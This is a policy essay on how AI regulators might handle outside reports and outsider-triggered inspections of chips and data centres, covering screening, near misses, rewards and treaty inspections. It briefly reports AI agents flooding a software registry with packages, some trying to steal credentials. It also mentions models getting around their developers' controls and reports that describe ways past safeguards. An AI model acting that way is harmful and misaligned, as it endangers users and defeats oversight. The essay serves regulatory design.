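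Like the office in the earlier example, an agency receives 1,000 outside reports a year and can investigate 50, but this time 20 are valid. (All the figures are invented.) If the agency picks 50 at random, it finds one valid report on average. If it first uses a quick screen that passes 80 percent of valid reports and 5 percent of invalid ones, 16 valid and 49 invalid reports remain. Investigating 50 of those 65 at random then finds about 12 valid reports.

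Then rivals or automated tools add 2,000 invalid reports. The same screen now passes 149 invalid reports along with the 16 valid ones, and 50 investigations find only about five of the valid ones. A stricter screen, which passes 60 percent of valid reports and 1 percent of invalid ones, does much better.

| Method | Valid reports found among 1,000 | Valid reports found among 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
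| 50 picked at random | 1 | 0.3 |
| Screen that passes 80% of valid and 5% of invalid reports | 12.3 | 4.8 |
| Screen that passes 60% of valid and 1% of invalid reports | 12 | 12 |

The stricter screen passes so few reports that the agency can investigate them all, even after the surge in reports. But it rejects eight valid reports every year, so an agency with enough staff to investigate everything that passed the looser screen would do better with that one. In a normal year, the stricter screen also leaves the agency with capacity for about 28 more investigations. The agency could use some of that capacity to investigate a random sample of rejected reports, because otherwise it would never learn how many valid ones it had rejected.

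Skilled rivals would do more damage than the table suggests. If 20 percent of the 2,000 extra reports were convincing enough to pass the looser screen, the agency would find fewer than two valid reports a year. At 15 minutes a report, the extra reports would also raise screening time from 250 hours to 750.

### Asking the developer

An outsider's report often raises a question that only the developer can answer. The agency can ask informally, which is quick and keeps relations friendly, or send a written request with a deadline. NHTSA once declined to open an investigation because it had discussed the problem with the manufacturer and expected the company to act. Four months later, the manufacturer had done nothing and couldn't recall the discussion.

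An agency needs legal authority to enforce a formal request. California's Office of Emergency Services has no authority under SB 53 to require a technical investigation or a follow-up report, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* and the recommendations for California published with it. LawAI recommends letting the office compel records and testimony, order a developer to investigate specific questions, and examine the developer's systems with outside experts. Developers would also have to preserve evidence of an incident for five years. LawAI's amendments would not require the office to read public reports, but these powers would make reading them more useful.

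Each request takes up the developer's time, so an agency should start with a narrow one. It might settle a complaint in a day by asking whether the developer ran a particular test and requesting the dated result.

Another option is to send outsiders to the developer first. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, developers give users, downstream developers and third parties a clear way to report incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute. This suits a customer who wants a flaw fixed, but someone who suspects the developer of hiding an incident should be able to go straight to the agency.

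### Answering the filer

NHTSA doesn't always meet its 120-day deadline for answering formal defect petitions. The 2023 audit found that the agency took 331 days to tell one petitioner it was granting the request and 695 days to deny another. Staff blamed limited resources and a surge in correspondence, and said managers needed more time to word denials tactfully.

A deadline therefore does little if an agency lacks the staff to meet it. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that NHTSA's workforce fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026.

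An automatic receipt is the easiest answer to give, but the filer learns nothing from it about the decision. Choosing a reason from a standard list, such as "not enough evidence" or "already under investigation", takes a few minutes and helps the filer judge whether to send more. Full written reasons let others check the agency's thinking. NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021) set out its reasons for rejecting the Tesla petition, but it appeared almost 13 months after Sparks had filed. An AI agency could give standard reasons for most reports and full reasons for those that allege severe harm and meet the evidence rule.

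Filers also need some way to challenge a refusal, or the agency can ignore a valid report without consequences. A second official could check any refusal of a severe allegation, and courts could have the power only to order the agency to give an overdue answer. Having a court review every refusal would be slower and would draw more staff away from new reports, as lawsuits over missed deadlines did at the Fish and Wildlife Service.

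That would still leave the agency checking itself, so an outside auditor should examine a sample of refusals each year. The 2015 vehicle audit found that screeners had recorded no justification for about 57 percent of the decisions it reviewed not to pursue a complaint, which no individual filer could have discovered.

### Who should see the reports?

The Wisconsin trooper had searched NHTSA's public website and found five complaints about the ignition switch in the same car model turning off during driving. The search helped the trooper make a connection that the agency's staff had missed. This is a strong argument for publishing reports, since researchers and victims can look for patterns that officials haven't noticed.

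Publishing reports about AI carries two risks that are less serious with reports about cars. A report may describe a method that still works for getting around a model's safeguards. Publication would also reward strategic filings, even if the agency never acted on them, because a company could tell customers that the government had received a safety complaint about its rival.

An agency could limit both risks by publishing reports only after it has reached a decision and the developer has had time to fix the problem. Until then, it could publish the number of reports of each kind. The delay would make it harder for outsiders to connect their experience with someone else's, so the agency would need to search for similar reports itself.

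Other developers may need to know about an incident sooner. LawAI points out that SB 53 lets officials share incident reports with several parts of government but not with developers exposed to the same failure. It recommends confidential alerts to those developers, sharing with other states under equivalent protections, and anonymised public findings. The alerts should leave out the filer's name and any commercial secrets, because competitors of the reported developer will read them.

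### Should near misses count?

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. A system that accepts only reports of injuries would exclude near misses and lose most of the chances to learn before someone gets hurt.

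The EU's definition of a serious incident covers harm that has already happened. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a developer's report on such an incident must include any related patterns the developer has found, which may include near misses. The regulator may therefore learn of those near misses only after a serious incident.

According to LawAI, OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack but not about an earlier incident. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI thinks OpenAI may not have reported this partly because it is unclear what developers must report. The registry's operators were well placed to notice the flood, so with a channel for outside reports, they could have told regulators about it whether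 or not OpenAI did.

LawAI would require developers in California to report near misses and specific events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, even if no harm results. Specific events make better triggers than a test of "materially increased catastrophic risk", because companies exploit vague or narrow definitions. Wei and Heim describe American data-breach laws that exempted encrypted data. Companies used the exemption even when the thief had also stolen the key. In states that closed the loophole, consumers made 13.1 percent fewer complaints about data breaches.

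Outsiders should be allowed to report near misses too, but the agency can't promise to investigate each one. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. At 300 to one, 20 harmful events a year would come with 6,000 near misses.

Aviation handles such numbers through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has issued over 8,150 alerts from more than 2.3 million reports, according to NASA's *CALLBACK*. That is about one alert for every 280 reports. An analyst screens each report and removes anything that could identify the sender. NASA runs the system because the Federal Aviation Administration recognised that people wouldn't trust a programme run by the agency that could punish them, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains.

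This success may be hard to copy. When the railway regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would cooperate as airlines have, because the developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical information. The aviation system also relies heavily on pilots and other professionals reporting events in their own work, often including their own mistakes. A victim who reports a developer usually wants the agency to act against it, which the agency can't do if it has promised not to punish anyone.

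Reports of near misses could go to a separate office that looks for patterns and issues warnings, while reports of alleged violations go to the enforcement agency. LawAI suggests a "safe harbour" in the EU that would protect developers from sanctions over incidents they report themselves. If that protection ended once an outsider had reported the incident, developers would have a reason to report first.

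### Three designs compared

The steps can fit into three broad designs, which differ in which reports the agency must review.

| Design | Could it ignore a valid report? | Could a rival use it to delay a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Discretionary review | Yes, and nobody outside might know | Only if officials choose to act on the rival's report |
| Mandatory review of every report by a deadline | Less easily, but reviews may be late or superficial | Yes, if the release has to wait for the review |
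| Mandatory review only for reports with defined evidence or from vetted filers | Yes, if the filer lacks the evidence | Yes, if the release has to wait and the rival has good evidence |

Discretionary review takes few resources and lets an agency with good judgement concentrate on the worst dangers, but it also lets an overworked or captured agency do nothing. It doesn't reliably protect the targets of reports either. Officials acted within about a day of Amazon's warning about Fable 5, and no reporting rules required them to act or slowed them down.

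Mandatory review of every outsider's report would have given the driver who wrote in 2005 a right to an answer, but it is expensive. If a proper review took one working day and an employee worked 236 days a year, 1,000 reports a year would need about four full-time reviewers and 3,000 would need about 13. An agency that couldn't hire enough reviewers would miss its deadlines, as NHTSA did, or meet them with quick denials, as the FDA sometimes did. A company's rivals could make this worse by sending more reports.

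Under the third design, the 2005 letter would probably have qualified, because a mechanic had reproduced the fault. Another complaint from that June would not have, because it reported only that the air bags hadn't deployed in a crash that injured someone. The agency could still read such complaints at its discretion and include them in its random checks. It would miss some valid reports under this design, but it would owe few enough reviews that it might be able to complete them.

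Requiring a working method of bypassing a model's safeguards won't keep rivals out, since competing developers are among the filers best able to produce one. A rule that a report never delays a release by itself, like the one Congress wrote for generic drugs, protects the developer being reported. Officials who want to stop a release should have to reproduce the problem and give the developer a chance to respond, even if only for a few hours. With that rule and a sworn statement of interests, the third design handles both failures better than the other two designs.

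An agency could use vetting to exclude its critics, so anyone who meets the evidence rule should get a review without being vetted. Vetted status would help people such as security researchers, who may have good reason for concern before they have full proof. They should earn it for the accuracy of their past reports, not the number, since the most experienced environmental groups won a smaller share of their suits than one-time plaintiffs did.

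## Should outsiders be able to trigger inspections of AI chips and data centres?

People can report a model's misbehaviour only after its developer has trained it. Compute oversight can start earlier, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips and only a few companies make them. A regulator would want to know who holds the chips, where they are, how large the operator's training run is, and whether the operator is keeping to any limit it has declared. Outsiders have sometimes traced chips to places where they shouldn't have been, but they have a much harder time telling what a chip is computing.

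### Which checks are already law

The United States requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces that rule. According to Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, a Chinese company can still generally rent restricted chips in another country if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

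Most other kinds of compute oversight are still proposals.

| Measure | What it would check | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US chip export controls | Who buys advanced chips, and in which country | In force |
| EU notice of large training runs | Whether a model took more than 10^25 operations to train | In force; developers must tell the Commission within two weeks |
| US reporting of training runs | Runs above 10^26 operations | A 2023 executive order required it; President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
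| Identity checks by cloud companies | Who rents chips from abroad | The Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024; still a proposal |
| Chip Security Act | Where exported chips are | A bill that Congress may add to the annual defence bill |
| International verification | Whether countries keep to agreed limits on AI training | No agreement exists |

The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported chips are, such as inspections, statements from the company, or a signal the chip sends when it comes online. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include the chip designer Nvidia, called such requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking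 Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would prevent an advanced chip from connecting until someone had verified its owner's licence to operate it.

Support for tighter controls has grown quickly. In late November, Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reported that a bill might win enough votes to override a presidential veto. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for several chip bills that committee members want in the defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

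### What outsiders can observe

A large data centre is hard to hide. Satellite images show the buildings, the cooling equipment and the electrical substation, and power permits often state how much electricity the site may draw. Electricity figures can also show that a company's account is implausible. Grunewald describes a Bangkok company, OBON, that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers. They would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. This is a good reason to ask to see the servers, though it doesn't prove that anyone smuggled them.

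Business records can be even more specific. Chinese financing filings indicate that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. According to the filings, the servers belong to a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes this. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports another case in which records revealed who had obtained restricted chips.

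Sometimes the evidence is in the chip itself. An independent firm took apart a chip sold by the Chinese technology company Huawei and found that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made it. *Issue Brief*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), credits that discovery with exposing a scheme in which Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2.9 million of TSMC's AI chip dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits.

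None of these methods reveals much about a training run. A site with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, could reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, in about 29 days. But a satellite image would look much the same if the chips were being used to answer customers' questions. A developer might also split a training run between several sites, or do more training on an existing model later. SB 53 counts that later training towards the threshold, so an outsider would need to add up operations performed over months.

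From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review each year how SB 53 defines the models and developers it covers. It must consider whether parties other than the developer can verify who falls under those definitions. A threshold based on training operations is hard for outsiders to verify, because they can estimate a site's computing capacity but need the developer's records to know how much computation took place. The number of chips at a site would be easier to verify, but a rule based on it would also cover data centres that never train a frontier model.

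### Tips to the export-control agency

Anyone can already send BIS a tip, but the agency has no general duty to investigate it. Still, tips can lead to enforcement. In March 2025, Singapore's authorities arrested three people over $390 million worth of AI servers after an anonymous tip, according to IAPS.

BIS's best-known current case apparently began without prompting from outsiders. It concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips and reportedly imported at least 136,000 of them between 2023 and November 2025. The Commerce Department opened the case in 2024 after its own monitoring of possible chip diversion turned up suspicious activity, as 黃 (2026) reports in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) updated the public on the investigation after a week of heavy press coverage.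 The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation but has announced no charges, and Megaspeed denies breaking the law.

BIS doesn't depend on outsiders for every lead, although IAPS argues that BIS knows little about where smuggling occurs. A tip is most useful when it reveals something that shipping records don't show, as when an employee reports seeing workers relabel a crate.

### Paying people who report smuggling

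The US Treasury's programme on money laundering and sanctions already rewards some informants, but only if the Treasury or the Justice Department takes action. A civil penalty from BIS alone doesn't count, so the programme leaves out many export violations.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a reward programme at BIS, modelled on the SEC's. The text that the US Senate (2026) took up on 20 May offers informants 10 to 30 percent of the money collected, the same share as the SEC's programme. Foreigners could file too, which matters because most chip smuggling happens abroad. The Senate passed the bill on the day it took up this text. The next step was a vote in the House, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025).

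The bill would impose an unusually strong duty to respond. Within 60 days of receiving a report, BIS would have to decide whether it was credible and, if so, open a formal investigation. It would also have to update the informant at least every 90 days. (The announcement from Senator Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), says every 30 days, but the Senate text says 90.) The bill doesn't define "credible" or let an informant challenge the decision, so an overworked agency could still dismiss a good report as not credible.

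To claim a reward, an informant would have to submit the information under penalty of perjury. BIS could bar people who repeatedly sent reports it didn't find credible. The bar would help with people who send thousands of tips, as some do to the SEC, but it would be hard to enforce against anonymous filers, whom the bill also allows.

The rewards could be far larger than what nearly all AI employees risk losing by speaking up. BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal sale. For a sale the size of the Singapore case, the maximum fine would be $780 million, and a 30 percent share would be $234 million.

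But the government may collect very little. Many smugglers are small resellers in places like Singapore and Malaysia. These resellers may have no American assets to seize and too little money to pay. IAPS reports that median annual penalties for export violations since fiscal year 2011 were $29 million. At 30 percent, informants in such a year would share less than $9 million. The fund that pays them would also receive fines only from cases the Commerce Department brings itself, so it might get nothing when the Justice Department takes over a case, as it did with Megaspeed.

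Someone could use the programme to hurt a competitor. A formal investigation wouldn't legally stop the target from doing business, but its suppliers might stop selling to it. In May 2025 BIS investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and the next month Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). American importers react similarly when an antidumping duty looks likely. If Megaspeed smuggled chips, it deserved to lose its supplier, but an innocent company would have suffered the same loss. BIS could reduce this effect by asking a supplier for records on several customers at once, without revealing which one it suspected.

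### Reports from chip makers and cloud companies

Nvidia knows who bought chips directly from it and can ask to see those chips, but it also makes money from the sales. As Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang insisted for years that there was no evidence of AI chip smuggling.

In late 2025, Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips. After visiting more warehouses, it said it had identified "substantially" all of them. Grunewald notes that Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, two of which said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia's later count may be right, but officials would be unwise to rely on it without seeing the chips or the records.

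A supplier may also try to find out what investigators know. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) describes reports, attributed to unnamed officials, that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Megaspeed investigators in August 2025 and said a senior Commerce official had given permission. The investigators declined a meeting. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book".

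It would help to legally require chip makers to report specific facts, such as an order far larger than the customer's known data-centre capacity, and to penalise them if they don't. Someone would still have to enforce this requirement. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a House member has called on the government to enforce a Biden-era rule intended to make chip makers check their customers properly.

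Cloud companies could provide information that satellites can't. They know who is paying, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, and they can often distinguish a training run from ordinary use by how the chips communicate, without reading the customer's data. But the largest cloud companies also develop AI models and compete with some of their customers. If the law asked them to report anything "suspicious", they could use their reports to make trouble for a rival. A rule that covered every customer above a certain number of chips and days would give them less discretion, but it would miss customers who split their work between accounts or providers, unless a government office could combine the reports.

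### Inspections at another country's request

American regulators need the host government's cooperation to inspect a data centre in another country. In June 2025, BIS staff visited Megaspeed together with Singaporean officers. Foreign governments may also struggle to get American help. In September 2025, Singapore asked the United States for help with its own Megaspeed investigation, and it later said that it had received "limited information or assistance".

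The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, contains a much stronger trigger. Any member state that suspects a violation can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The treaty's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, or 31, vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. An accused state therefore can't block an inspection with a few friendly votes, as it might if the council had to approve each one.

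Afterwards, the council reviews whether the accuser abused its right and can consider making it pay some of the cost. This deters abuse better than a filing fee, because a state that files in good faith needn't expect to pay.

These time limits would work less well for AI. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country, and may take up to 108 more hours to let them inside the site. In that time it could stop a training run in seconds and delete the records, though it could hardly remove a hundred thousand chips unnoticed. An AI treaty would have to require the operator to preserve its records from the moment it learned of the inspection request.

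The same problem affects inspections under ordinary law. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March mentions only "periodic" audits. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice, because otherwise a company could move the evidence.

No state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years. The threat of one may have deterred some violations, but states also had good reasons not to ask. An accuser might have to reveal how it obtained its information, the accused might ask for an inspection in return, and a guilty state that had hidden the evidence could claim that the inspectors had cleared it. With no requests, nobody learned whether 12 hours is long enough to recognise an abusive one.

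A vote would also work poorly in an agreement between two countries, such as the United States and China, because there would be no neutral majority. A quota might work better. Under New START, a nuclear arms treaty, the United States and Russia could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. This let each side inspect without making an accusation, while the limit kept either from harassing the other with constant visits. Outsiders such as satellite analysts could help a government choose where to use its quota.

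### What it costs to pause a training run

*Illustration: an inspection stops a data centre.* A report leads officials to pause 100,000 chips for 14 days. If each chip's time is worth $2 an hour, the cost is

*100,000 × $2 × 24 × 14 = $67.2 million*

The investigation would cost the developer 67 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, not counting any loss of its lead over competitors.

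Suppose a rival expects to gain $50 million from the two-week delay and can prepare a report for $100,000. Under the filing rule, the report is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.2 percent chance of causing a pause. (The rival's figures are invented too.)

The inspectors could instead let the chips run and order the developer to preserve its records, including logs of each computing job, electricity readings, and the copies of the model that developers normally save during training. If this took $500,000 of staff time and storage, it would cost less than a hundredth as much as the pause, and the rival would gain almost nothing.

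Officials would also need less evidence to order the preservation of records than to order a pause. A pause that would prevent $1 billion of damage is worthwhile if the report has a 6.7 percent chance of being right. Preserving records might prevent only a tenth as much damage, because a dangerous run could continue while inspectors read the records, but it would still be worthwhile at a 0.5 percent chance.

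Records are useful only if the developer can't easily fake them. An inspector could rerun a short stretch of training from one saved copy of the model and check whether the result closely matches the next saved copy. The inspector could also check the power company's meter. If the site used far more electricity than its declared jobs required, the developer would have to explain what the extra power was used for. These methods would need testing before a treaty relied on them, especially against a government that also controlled the power company.

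Officials would still sometimes need to stop the chips, for example if a model was attacking other computers or the operator had begun to delete records. They could limit the cost of a mistake by having the order expire after 48 hours unless a judge or a second official renewed it. At the same prices, a 48-hour pause would cost $9.6 million.

### Keeping secrets from rivals

A competitor might want an inspection because it could reveal information about a rival, even if it caused no delay. A visitor to a data centre could learn how the operator connects its chips, and the records of a training run could show how the developer builds its models. Model weights are even more sensitive, since anyone who copied them could run the model without paying to train it.

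The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the host cover sensitive equipment and log off computers before inspectors enter a room. That works in a chemical plant because inspectors are looking for chemicals, but in a data centre the computers are the evidence. Inspectors would need to read selected records on the developer's own machines, under supervision, and leave without copies. The filer should learn the conclusion but not see the records, and the team should include no one who works for a competitor. The Convention similarly lets the host refuse an observer from the accusing state, although the inspectors must note the refusal in their report.

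Counting a company's chips exposes much less than examining a training run. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to inventory all its chips, and a government inspector could count them and check their serial numbers without seeing any customer's work. An outsider with shipping records, or evidence that a company bought far more servers than it could power, should be able to trigger a count fairly easily. A request to examine a training run should need more evidence because it puts more secrets at risk. That evidence would probably come from an employee or a cloud company, since few others could know enough to justify the request.
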